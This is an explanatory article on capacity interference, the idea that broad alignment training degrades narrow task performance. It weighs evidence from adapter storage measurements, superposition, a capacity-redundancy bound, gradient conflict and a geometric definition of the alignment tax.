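# Capacity interference between broad alignment training and narrow task performance

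## The claim and the terms it needs

Alignment training is any training meant to give a language model chosen values or behaviours. After it, a model sometimes does worse at a task it used to do well. Capacity interference is a proposed explanation for this loss, in which the model has limited capacity and learning the values takes up some of what the task had been using. The concern is greatest when the alignment training is broad, with data that cover many values or many kinds of situation, and the task is narrow, with a limited kind of input and a definite standard of success. Sending a query to the right handler and flagging a harmful message are both narrow tasks. Interference on its own is a wider term for any loss on one task that comes from training on another, whatever the mechanism.

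*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports a loss of roughly this kind. Yuan took a model with about four billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) and tuned it for work on American company filings. One task was routing, in which the model reads a query and replies with one of five fixed labels. The tuned model gave the right label on 93.75% of 160 test queries. Yuan then trained it further on 549 pairs of better and worse answers. In 378 pairs, the better answer was long analytical prose and the worse one was a shortened version without its figures and dates. In the other 171, the better answer used the right software tool and the worse one used a wrong tool. Over eight runs, routing accuracy fell to 63.59% on average, and the worst run ended below 49%. After this training, about a quarter of the replies were permitted labels that were wrong for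 the query, and another tenth were labels outside the permitted five. The score on a related task, extracting the ticker, section and date from a passage, fell only from 97.50% to 96.95%.

Yuan's pairs teach a style of answer and a choice of tool. These are far from a broad set of values, so the case is more an analogy for the problem than an instance of it. The routing labels are short, while the preferred answers are long. Yuan notes that performance fell most on the job least like the preferred style, but does not claim a cause based on only three jobs.

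### How training changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes pretraining as running the model over large collections of text and adjusting its weights to make the token that came next more probable. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight moved slightly. Each training step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the learning rate controls how far they move.

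Supervised fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of demonstrations, each a prompt paired with the reply the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both methods to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and had people rank the model's answers to about 33,000 more. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the score for reinforcement learning.

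Preference optimisation, in the form that Yuan used, skips the reward model and works on the pairs directly. Let r(y) be the log-probability per token of an answer y under the model in training, minus the same quantity under a frozen copy of the starting model. The margin for a pair is

m = β [r(better) − r(worse)],

with β a fixed scale, and training lowers −log σ(m), where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls if the better answer gains probability, and it falls just as well if the worse one loses it. In Yuan's runs, which included an extra term to hold the better answers steady, at least 96% of the growth in the margin came from the worse answers losing probability.

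Fine-tuning can train an adapter, a small addition to the model's weights, while the original weights stay frozen. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common kind of adapter, a weight matrix W of size d × k stays fixed while training learns two thin matrices, B of size d × r and A of size r × k, and the model computes with W + BA. The rank, r, is the maximum number of independent directions the change can have. It also determines the number of trainable parameters, which is r(d + k) instead of dk. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 gives 65,536 trainable parameters instead of nearly 17 million. Yuan's adapter had rank 8, was applied to only eight of the model's 32 layers, and amounted to 0.034% of the model's parameters.

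The preference stage continued training the same adapter that had learned the filing jobs. Routing labels appeared only in the first stage, and routing fell 30 points. Tool calls appeared in both stages and fell 3.5 points. The extraction format appeared in neither stage, so that skill presumably sat mostly in the frozen weights, and extraction lost almost nothing. An adapter short of capacity would produce this pattern, but so would forgetting, in which later updates overwrite the weights that routing relied on. Forgetting can happen even when the adapter has capacity to spare.

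### The argument

Set out in steps, the capacity claim is this:

1. What is being trained (a whole model, or an adapter) can hold only a bounded amount.
2. Training on the narrow task and the values together reaches that bound.
3. The values need room that the narrow task cannot share.
4. So the narrow task loses.

The argument's conclusion does not yet follow. If the values and the narrow task together need more capacity than the model has, and cannot share it, something must get worse, but it might be the values or a third skill that nobody tested. To conclude that the narrow task gets worse, the argument must also assume that training favours the values, perhaps because they come last or make up most of the data. This assumption is often plausible, but it depends on the order and mixture of training, which developers can change without adding capacity.

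A model's capacity is bounded, since a finite number of weights at finite precision can take only finitely many settings. It would help to measure, in the same units, how large that capacity is and how much of it the values learned in alignment training use.

Most of the disagreement is over whether training reaches the bound. One sign that it does would be a loss in performance that more training cannot repair. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) shows this in small artificial networks trained on 32 tasks of decreasing frequency. On tasks beyond a network's capacity, performance stayed close to that of always guessing the average, even when training was extended from 100,000 steps to a million. A skill that was merely slow to learn would have improved. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a similar effect in tiny language models. One model recalled capital cities perfectly when it trained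 on them alone, but about 88% of the time when it also had to learn arithmetic.

Models of ordinary size show less evidence of reaching a capacity limit. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) reports fine-tuning models on survey answers for ten values, one value at a time. For Falcon3 7B, which has seven billion parameters, the average score fell from 68.10% to 65.85% on a broad knowledge test and from 80.44% to 80.26% on school mathematics. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added documents about how AI systems behave to the pretraining data, and average benchmark scores dropped by two to four points. These small losses are only weak evidence against the claim that training routinely reaches a capacity limit, because a single value may need little capacity and a general benchmark may miss damage to one narrow skill (an average over Yuan's three jobs would have fallen by only 11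 points).

The premise about sharing can be stated as a limit on information. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) bounds the information that a shared internal representation carries about each task's correct answers, summed over the tasks. The upper limit is C + R, where C is the capacity of the representation and R is the redundancy of the answers, which is the sum of their separate entropies (the bits needed to specify each alone) minus their joint entropy. Two unrelated yes-or-no questions need two bits between them, so a one-bit representation cannot hold both answers. If the answers always agree, R is one bit, and one bit is enough for both. A test of this premise would compare narrow tasks that overlap to different degrees with the values being trained. For example, harmlessness training should reduce the performance of a filter for harmful messages less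 than that of a router.

Closeness can also do harm. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) gives an example with the roles reversed, where the values suffer instead of the narrow task. Models that had acquired compassion for animals in an intermediate stage of training went through supervised fine-tuning on either helpfulness data or coding data. Helpfulness data pushed their compassion scores 1.12 standard deviations below those of the base model, which had never had the compassion training. Models tuned on coding data ended about level with the base model, so they may have lost some of their acquired compassion too. But a shortage of capacity does not by itself explain why helpfulness data did more harm than coding data, unless helpfulness data also needed more capacity.

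One way to test whether the values displace the task is to hold the values fixed and see whether the loss remains. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of refusals, and its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they instead trained it on the same safety data rephrased in the model's own words, accuracy was 48.7%, and the average safety score was 96.3%, compared with 99.5% for the original wording. A defender of the capacity claim can answer that the model also needs capacity to store an unfamiliar style. That may be right, but it would mean that the wording used most of the capacity and the values used little.

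### A comparison that would isolate capacity

Suppose a team has a fixed set of routing examples. It trains one adapter on these alone, a second with value data mixed in, and a third with an equal amount of unrelated text mixed in instead. The routing examples appear the same number of times in each run. The team then repeats all this at several adapter ranks or model sizes. Let G be the routing score with unrelated text minus the routing score with value data. Capacity interference predicts that G is large at low rank and shrinks towards zero as the rank rises. If G stays level as capacity grows, the cause is more likely something like gradient conflict, in which the update that improves the values makes routing worse. If unrelated text lowers the routing score as much as value data does at every rank, the drop is not specific to value data.

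The choice of control text matters because unrelated text can also use capacity. Prose that the model already predicts well adds training steps but needs almost no storage, while a list of invented facts needs a lot. It would be better to run both controls. If the capacity claim is correct, training on the invented facts should hurt routing about as much as training on values that need equal storage, and training on the familiar prose should hardly hurt it.

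*The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how unequal amounts of training data can look like a capacity limit. The study used pairs of mathematical skills, with no values involved, and compared training on both skills with training on one at ranks from 4 to 128. For algebra and calculus, adding the second skill lowered accuracy by 16.5 points at rank 4 and raised it by 8 points at rank 128, as a capacity limit would predict. However, the single-skill runs had half as many training rows. Once every run had 622 rows, adding the second skill lowered accuracy by between 0 and 2.8 points at all six ranks, with no steady trend. About two thirds of the original change had come from the single-skill runs getting worse as rank rose, a sign of overfitting to too little data. Chen and colleagues add that even in a simple linear model with no capacity limit, splitting a fixed training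 budget between two skills is enough to make the second one look harmful. They graded their own evidence for a capacity effect as mixed.

Changing an adapter's rank also changes more than its room. In *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild* (2026), ordinary adapters of higher rank overlapped more with the directions that an earlier task used, so a larger adapter could overwrite more of that task. This effect works against the one the comparison looks for and could hide it. The comparison also has to control for learning rate, which affected the result about as much as rank did in Chen and colleagues' runs. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin and colleagues found that a smaller learning rate, which adds no room, reduces the loss of general capabilities from fine-tuning on a specialized domain.

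### "Alignment tax" names a loss

Most of the experiments report their results as an alignment tax, or a safety tax when the training is for safety. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, used the phrase "alignment tax" in a talk in August 2019 and, according to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page records a broad sense of the term, which covers everything extra that aligning a system requires, including developers' time and computing power, as well as any performance lost. Experimental papers use the term only for the lost performance.

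In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured such a tax without any alignment training. They gave models of different sizes a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The small models got worse at tasks such as coding, presumably because the prompt confused them, while the large ones did about as well as before. The prompt didn't change the weights, so the small models' losses can't have come from values displacing skills there.

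Ouyang and colleagues applied the term to a drop in performance that did come from training. During reinforcement learning, InstructGPT got worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in updates on pretraining text greatly reduced these drops, and people liked the model's answers as much as before. A network of the same size could evidently hold most of both the tested skills and the preferred behavior, which is evidence against limited capacity as the main cause in this case.

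The alignment tax is usually calculated by subtraction. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on a general test before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) performs the same subtraction on an average of benchmarks and calls the result catastrophic forgetting, although a drop in score doesn't show what caused it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates the two terms. It uses "alignment tax" only for suppression, where the skill remains in the model and careful prompting brings it back, and treats a jump in error on pretraining text as the sign of forgetting. Under that usage, a skill that no prompt could recover because the model lacked room for it would not count as alignment tax, although the subtraction would include the whole loss.

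## What it means for a model to run out of room

The capacity claim is that training reaches a limit, and "capacity" can mean at least three limits. A model's weights can store only so many bits. Its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, can represent only so many features, such as "this is a question" or "this request is dangerous", before the features interfere with one another. And an adapter of a given rank can change each weight matrix in only so many independent directions. A model can reach one of these limits without reaching the others. For example, an adapter with a million unused bits of storage might still have too few directions to treat routing queries and moral questions differently.

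### Bits stored in the weights

Measuring how much a model stores requires data whose information content is known exactly. Ordinary text is unsuitable because nobody knows how much of a sentence is new and how much follows from the rest of the language. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented people. They gave each person a name, out of 160 million possible names, and drew a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists. Each person carries about 47.6 bits of information, excluding the name. A million such people carry about 55 million bits, including names.

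Allen-Zhu and Li turned these facts into English biographies and trained GPT-2-style models on them from scratch, with one million to half a billion parameters. They measured prediction error only on the tokens that carry a fact, because predicting words like "was born on" requires no knowledge of the person. The amount stored is the number of bits in the facts minus the number the model has not learned. It peaked at just over 2 bits per parameter for deep and shallow models alike, and no model went above 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, storing a million biographies takes a model of about 27 million parameters.

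That figure applies to models trained on each fact 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding each trained weight to 8 bits barely reduced storage, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li shows that a model can store much less useful knowledge even when it has room for more. They mixed junk text into the training data, seven tokens of it for each useful one. With 100 exposures to the useful facts, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful passage, the models stored half as much as they did without the junk. The token adds practically no room, so most of the original shortfall must have come from training using the room badly, not from the model being full.

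Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, did away with language altogether. Their sequences had 64 tokens, each a random pick from 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence 704. Nothing in one sequence helps to predict another. If a trained model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), a compression program can use the model to write x in −log₂ p(x) bits, and the saving is what the model has memorised:

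stored(x) = 704 − (−log₂ p(x)).

They added this up over the whole dataset and repeated this with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss the best possible weights.

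*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. One result is for facts conveyed in English and the other is for arbitrary strings, so some of the gap may come from capacity used to store the English wording. Allen-Zhu and Li found slightly lower storage when each person had a single fixed biography, which they attributed to models memorising the sentences as well as the facts.

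A model can keep learning after its capacity is full. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on web text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then memorised less of each passage and predicted unseen text better. One theory they mention is that a full model has to share information between passages, and that this sharing is generalisation. Pretrained models are probably full. At 3.6 bits per parameter, eight billion parameters hold about 3.6 gigabytes, and the model of that size that Morris and colleagues give as an example learned from roughly seven terabytes of text. If so, alignment training that updates every weight starts with a full model and has to displace some of what it has stored. The lost information could easily be unimportant, such as the exact wording of an old web page.

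### Features represented in activations

An activation made of n numbers has n directions at right angles to one another. If each feature took one of those directions, a model could represent n features without confusing them. In superposition, a model represents more than n features by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied this in small artificial networks.

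A network can represent three features, A, B and C, in an activation of two numbers by making them arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only A is present, the activation is A's arrow. Reading along A gives 1, and reading along B or C gives the cosine of 120 degrees, −0.5. If the network sets negative readings to zero, these false readings disappear, so two dimensions can hold three features without error as long as only one is present at a time. When A and B are both present, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half what it should be.

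How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is independently present 1% of the time, B or C disturbs A in about 2% of the cases when A is present. If each is present half the time, B or C disturbs A in 75% of those cases. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) gives the same two conditions for superposition to work well. The features must be sparse, meaning rarely present, and the network needs a nonlinear step to filter out the interference.

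So a model doesn't become full at any fixed number of features. Each added feature reduces accuracy somewhat, and more so if it is often present alongside others. On this account, a value that bears on nearly every reply, such as honesty, would take up much more room than one that bears only on medical records. The survey also reports that toy networks represent features according to how much each one reduces the training loss. This would help explain which features suffer when room is short, a question the capacity argument leaves open. Learning a narrow task that makes up a small part of the training data does little to reduce the total loss, so its features would be among the first to suffer. This is an extrapolation from toy networks, though, and would need testing with actual values and tasks.

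Elhage and colleagues had reasons to think that real networks use superposition too. Many neurons in real networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Neurons in the early layers of language models are often extremely polysemantic, which is consistent with the toy networks because features in those layers should be very sparse. They expected superposition to carry over to real models but were much less sure that the exact geometry would.

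Later work has made polysemantic neurons weaker evidence of a shortage. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes such neurons from superposition, which it treats as one possible cause. According to the survey, Lecomte and colleagues proved in 2024 that random initialisation can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with more neurons than features. A neuron that responds to both a routing label and a moral consideration would therefore not show that the model was short of neurons. Crowding also seems to vary within a model. The survey cites experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in which early layers held many features in superposition while middle layers had neurons dedicated to single high-level features.

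Attempts to reduce superposition suggest that making room for some features leaves less for others. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes a network in superposition as a compressed version of a larger hypothetical one with a neuron for every concept. It reports that changing the activation function increased the number of neurons with a single meaning but made other neurons harder to interpret. The features displaced from the single-meaning neurons may have moved into the others.

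### Directions an adapter can change

A LoRA adapter of rank r computes r numbers from the activation that enters a weight matrix and uses only those numbers to adjust the matrix's output. Even a rank-1 adapter usually makes many changes to the model, because it sits on many matrices and has a separate direction at each.

An adapter's rank is a poor guide to how much it can store. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token measurement on adapters attached to a frozen model of 2.2 million parameters. Three of the adapters had about 37,000 parameters each but differed in rank and placement. The rank-8 adapter stored the least. It was on the attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text. The rank-5 adapter stored 50% more than that and was on the MLP matrices, which process each position separately.

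| Source | Weights in training | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Whole model | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2.0–2.3 |
| Morris and colleagues | Whole model | Random tokens | 3.5–3.8 |
| Tan and colleagues | Whole 2.2M model | Random tokens | 3.95 |
| | Adapter, attention only, rank 8 | Random tokens | 2.03 |
| | Adapter, MLP only, rank 5 | Random tokens | 3.06 |
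| | Adapter, all matrices, rank 3 | Random tokens | 2.99 |
| | Adapter, all matrices, rank 1 | Random tokens | 2.39 |
| | Adapter, all matrices, rank 16 | Random tokens | 3.40 |

When the adapter stays on the same matrices, a higher rank adds storage. Going from rank 1 to rank 16 multiplied the parameters by 16 and the stored bits by about 23. Raising the rank therefore adds both directions and bits, so a loss that disappears at high rank could have come from a shortage of either.

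### The capacity-redundancy inequality

In *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, Asif Khan derives the limit of C + R for a model that computes one representation of its input and uses it for several tasks. The limit includes R because values and a narrow task can share room in that representation.

X is the input, Z is the representation, and Y₁ to Y_T are the correct answers to the T tasks. H(Y) is the entropy of an answer Y, and H(Y|Z) is the entropy left once Z is known. The information that Z carries about Y is I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). The capacity C is the most information Z can carry about X, and R is again the redundancy of the answers. The derivation takes four steps.

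1. Add up the information about each task: Σ I(Z;Yₜ) = Σ H(Yₜ) − Σ H(Yₜ|Z).
2. Rewrite both sums using redundancy. Σ H(Yₜ) equals H(Y₁,…,Y_T) + R, and Σ H(Yₜ|Z) equals H(Y₁,…,Y_T|Z) + Δ, where Δ is the redundancy that remains among the answers once Z is known.
3. Subtract: Σ I(Z;Yₜ) = I(Z;Y₁,…,Y_T) + R − Δ. Redundancy is never negative, so the left side is at most I(Z;Y₁,…,Y_T) + R.
4. The model computes Z from X alone, so Z cannot carry more information about the answers than it carries about X, which is at most C.

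This gives

Σ I(Z;Yₜ) ≤ C + R.

A representation has 1 bit of capacity to record two yes-or-no labels, A and B, each "yes" half the time. The limit is 1 bit in total if the labels are independent and 2 bits if they are identical. With independent labels, the representation can record A perfectly and leave B at chance. If it gives half a bit to each, accuracy on each can be at most about 89%. If the labels agree 90% of the time, R is about 0.53 and the limit is 1.53 bits, which the representation reaches by copying A.

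A representation can also fall well short of the limit. Suppose the labels A and B are independent and Z records only whether they agree. Z then holds a full bit about the pair but no information about either label alone, so Δ is 1 and uses up the whole allowance.

If each of T tasks needs at least b bits, then Tb ≤ C + R, so C must be at least Tb − R. For unrelated tasks, R is zero and the capacity needed grows in proportion to the number of tasks. If capacity is fixed, the average information per task can be no more than C/T. Khan concludes that adding unrelated tasks without adding capacity must eventually harm some of them, but no task has to suffer until Tb exceeds C.

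This is hard to apply to alignment training because C is the information about a single input that reaches the answers, which is closer to room in activations than to room in weights. The inequality also adds up the answers to every task on the same input, but a routing query normally needs only a routing label, and a model that recognises such a query can use its whole representation for that label. Khan allows for this with a second version of the bound, in which capacity can vary with side information such as which task is being requested. The original version applies most strongly when a task and a value apply to the same input, as they do for a router that must also notice dangerous queries.

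Even then, the task requires little information, since choosing among five labels takes at most 2.3 bits and a danger flag adds at most one more. Khan bounds the capacity C of a single LoRA matrix of rank r, assuming some noise in the r numbers that pass through it: C ≤ (r/2) log₂(1 + s), where s is the average ratio of signal strength to noise. With a rank of 8 and an s of 100, the limit is about 27 bits. But 100 is only an illustrative value, and the noise is an assumption that keeps the calculation finite. The formula shows how C grows with rank, but we can't use it to tell whether a particular adapter is full.

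### What the clustered adapters showed

Khan also tested the idea on BERT, a small pretrained language model, using short texts labelled with emotions. The twelve most common emotions served as twelve yes-or-no tasks on the same texts, which fits the theory well. Khan compared a single adapter trained on all twelve tasks with six adapters of the same total rank, each trained on a group of emotions with similar gradients. The score was the probability that the model rates a random text with the emotion above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

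At a total rank of 8, the single adapter scored 0.708 on average and the grouped adapters scored 0.821. At rank 32, the scores were 0.682 and 0.813. The gains were uneven across emotions. At rank 12, amusement rose from 0.564 to 0.809 and gratitude hardly moved from 0.98, while optimism fell from 0.653 to 0.585. On eight varied standard language tests, the gain at rank 8 was much smaller, from 0.712 to 0.723. Khan attributes the difference to redundancy, because emotions overlap more than those tests do, which gives grouped tasks more to share.

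Other results in the same paper make capacity an unlikely explanation for the gain. The single adapter scored 0.744 at rank 4 and 0.682 at rank 32, so eight times the rank did not help. Random groupings did nearly as well as careful ones (0.800 against 0.821 at rank 8, and 0.824 against 0.827 at rank 12 in an earlier set of runs), so splitting the tasks up evidently mattered much more than putting related tasks together. In those earlier runs, a single rank-4 adapter scored 0.725 with plain training and 0.903 when the training procedure removed the parts of the emotions' gradients that opposed one another. A rank-4 adapter therefore had enough capacity for a far better solution than plain training found.

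### A rough estimate for one adapter

Storage is the easiest kind of capacity to compare with a real training run. This estimate is rough, and several of its inputs are guesses. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with 1.57 million parameters, about the size of the one Yuan trained on filings, could hold about 3.1 million bits, or 390 kilobytes.

Yuan's preference stage used 549 pairs. If the model only has to learn which answer in each pair is better, that is one bit per pair, and 549 bits would take up less than 0.02% of the adapter. At the other extreme, the adapter might memorise every word. *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, uses the prediction error summed over the first pass through a dataset as an upper bound on the bits needed to memorise it. For typical language-model data, this is about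 one bit per token. If the two answers in a pair total 1,000 tokens, memorising the pairs would take at most about 549,000 bits, or 17% of the adapter.

The same adapter had already learned from 862 examples in the earlier stage. At 500 tokens each, those examples would add another 431,000 bits, which still brings the total to less than a third of what the adapter could hold. Routing needs little of that capacity, since even memorizing 862 five-way labels would take only 2,000 bits. On these numbers, a lack of storage was not the reason Yuan's router failed.

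Thinking Machines Lab did the same kind of count for reinforcement learning. A run on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each and at most one bit of feedback per attempt, supplies at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on the eight-billion-parameter model they used has three million parameters. In their experiments, such adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning, as expected from the count.

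In supervised training on larger datasets, by contrast, the low-rank adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank. Their learning slowed but did not plateau. This complicates the test of whether extra training restores lost performance, because an adapter short of capacity may keep improving, but too slowly to be useful.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter is the least certain part of the estimate. It comes from models that were trained on each fact 1,000 times with every weight free to change, whereas an adapter changes only a few weights and acts through a network it cannot alter. Tan and colleagues removed some of this doubt by measuring adapters directly. Rank-1 adapters on all the linear layers of the openly available model Qwen2.5 stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per parameter at model sizes of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

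But the figure dropped to 0.53 bits per parameter when their adapter covered only the attention layers of the smaller Qwen model, and at a higher learning rate such an adapter stored nothing measurable. At 0.53 bits per parameter, a 1.57-million-parameter adapter could hold about 830,000 bits, which would be too few to memorise every token of both of Yuan's stages.

The measurement conditions were also unusual. Tan and colleagues trained for at least 16,000 steps for their main measurements, whereas fine-tuning on a few hundred pairs normally takes far fewer. A pretrained model also starts at a disadvantage on random data because it was trained to predict language. Before training, the smaller Qwen model needed 1,068 bits to encode a 704-bit sequence, and the adapter had to remove that excess before the method could register any storage. The same model's rank-1 adapter stored 54% of the bits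 in 3,200 sequences, but the method detected no storage when the adapter was trained on 6,400, though it doesn't count sequences that are only partly learned. An overloaded adapter may therefore hold much less than its capacity.

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to use very little of the available capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter of 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit addition problems. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could have stored 4.4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those examples after supervised training and about 57 after reinforcement learning. Addition is an easy case, since the model already solved 77% of the problems, and the measure excludes whatever the adapter learned about addition in general.

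Another training set contained hidden random eight-digit numbers that the model could learn only by rote. After three passes through the set, supervised training had stored 4.5 of a number's 26.4 bits if the number appeared once in the set, and 23.8 bits if it appeared 16 times. Here the number of repetitions limited how much the model memorized, and the adapter was far from full.

The estimate changes when there is a lot of value data, as there would be in broad alignment training. Ten thousand dialogues of 500 tokens each contain up to five million bits, more than the 1.57-million-parameter adapter could memorise, although it might learn the values in them without memorising the text. A rank-16 adapter on every linear layer of a seven-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. By Tan and colleagues' calculation, it could hold about 80 million bits, enough to store those dialogues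 sixteen times over.

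## Conflicting gradients

Yuan's adapter probably had spare capacity, but routing still got worse. A gradient step depends only on the training error, not on what else uses the weights it changes. Two tasks that share weights can therefore harm each other's performance even if many other weights are unused.

Gradients can conflict even when a model has the capacity for both the narrow task and the values taught by alignment training. In a toy model with two weights, x and y, suppose the error on the narrow task is ½(x − 1)² and the error on the values is ½(y − 2x − 1)². Both errors are zero at x = 1 and y = 3. At the starting point x = y = 0, however, the direction that reduces the narrow task's error fastest is n = (1, 0), which raises x, while the direction for the values is v = (−2, 1), which lowers it.

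Two gradients conflict when their inner product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is negative. Here n = (1, 0) and v = (−2, 1) are the gradients with their signs flipped, so that they point towards lower error. Flipping both signs leaves the inner product unchanged, and n · v = 1 × (−2) + 0 × 1 = −2, so the gradients conflict. The sum of the two directions is (−1, 1), which has an inner product of 3 with v and −1 with n, so a small step that way improves the values and harms the narrow task. Adding a thousand weights that neither task uses would not change these results, because both directions would have zeros there.

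If training continues on both tasks, this harm is temporary. The narrow task's gradient grows as x falls, and with a small enough learning rate the combined training ends at (1, 3). The harm lasts if the model learns the narrow task first and then trains only on the values, as often happens in alignment training. Starting from (1, 0), where the narrow task's error is zero, training on the values alone stops at (−0.2, 0.6), the nearest point where their error is zero. This raises the narrow task's error to 0.72, even though both errors are zero at (1, 3). Conflict affects which weights training reaches, whereas Khan's capacity-redundancy inequality limits what any weights could achieve.

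### Projection and weighted sums

Yu, Kumar and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). When two gradients conflict, their method removes from each one the part that points against the other, then adds what remains. In the toy model:

n′ = n − (n · v / |v|²) v = (1, 0) + 0.4 (−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)

v′ = v − (n · v / |n|²) n = (−2, 1) + 2 (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The sum is (0.2, 1.4). Its inner product is 0.2 with n and 1 with v, so a small step now helps both tasks, although the values improve only a third as fast as they did under the plain sum.

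The projected step also equals 3n + 1.4v, so with two tasks, this kind of projection is a weighted sum whose weights change from step to step. Multiplying the narrow task's error by any number between 2 and 2.5 would also have helped both tasks here.

Two papers from 2022 tested this point experimentally. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues found that adding the tasks' losses, with the usual regularisation from single-task training, did as well as specialised methods such as projection. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues found that specialised methods had no advantage over a weighted sum of the losses with well-tuned weights. If these results hold, gradients may still conflict, but projection would be one of several ways to choose a trade-off between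 tasks.

Hu and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) that, for linear models too small to fit every task, a weighted sum of the task losses cannot in general reach all the best trade-offs, whatever its weights, and is especially likely to miss the balanced ones. If this carries over to language models, the choice between weighting and projection would matter most where capacity is short. In Khan's emotion experiment, removing opposed parts of the gradients greatly improved a rank-4 adapter, but the baseline was plain training, and a tuned weighting might have recovered some of that gain.

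All of this assumes that both tasks are in the training data. If a team trains a finished router on values with no routing examples in the mixture, it has no routing gradient to weight, so it has to know in advance which changes would damage routing.

### The alignment tax as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a geometric definition of such damage. It uses directions in a model's activations at one layer, not directions in its weights. The safety direction v* has length 1 and points the way an activation has to move for the model to become safer. Each capability also has a direction, the gradient of its score with respect to the activation, and together these directions span the capability subspace C. The tax rate is

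τ = ‖P_C v*‖²,

where P_C v* is the part of the safety direction that lies in C. With a single capability at an angle α to the safety direction, τ is cos²α.

Suppose alignment training can move the activation by a distance of at most B. Moving it straight along v* gains B units of safety. If no capability may change, training can gain at most B√(1 − τ). This is 98% of the full gain when τ is 0.04 and 45% when τ is 0.8, the value that the same calculation gives for v and n in the toy model.

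When some change in a single capability is acceptable, the best safety gain ΔS for a capability change ΔC is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

When the safety and capability directions are at right angles, safety can gain the full B with no change in capability. At other angles, the result depends on the sign of cos α, which is lost because τ squares it. If the two directions coincide, τ is 1 and each gain in safety brings an equal gain in capability. At τ = 1, a safety gain requires a capability loss only if the directions are opposed, though Young describes this as true of τ = 1 in general. A later result in the paper does allow capability improvements to add to safety. A high tax rate therefore shows that the directions overlap, but the overlap is harmful only when cos α is negative.

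Capacity enters this account through the packing of features. Some capabilities overlap with safety because of how the two occur in the data, and this part of the tax, τ₀, remains in a model of any width. Others are unrelated to safety and overlap with it only because many features have to share d dimensions. If those features point in random directions, the expected rate is about

τ = τ₀ + m′/d,

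where m′ is the number of unrelated capabilities. Forty of them in 4,096 dimensions add about 0.01. The term m′/d is capacity interference of the sort that superposition would cause, and it shrinks as models get wider, unless the number of unrelated capabilities grows just as fast. Young suggests plotting the loss on each task against width. A loss that keeps falling would point to packing, and one that levels off to an overlap that more room cannot remove.

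Young's geometry also implies that protecting a narrow task can ease a conflict between two values or create one. Suppose the two values have orthogonal directions, and the narrow task's direction has an inner product of 0.5 with one and −0.5 with the other. If training must leave the narrow task unchanged, the task's direction is removed from both value directions. The cosine between them then rises from 0 to 1/3, so improving one value tends to improve the other. If both inner products are 0.5, the cosine falls to −1/3 and the values start to conflict.

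Young reports no measurements and says that the earlier findings consistent with the theory would also fit any account in which overlap can vary continuously. Yuan suggests that the uneven losses on the filing tasks may be an instance of Young's account.

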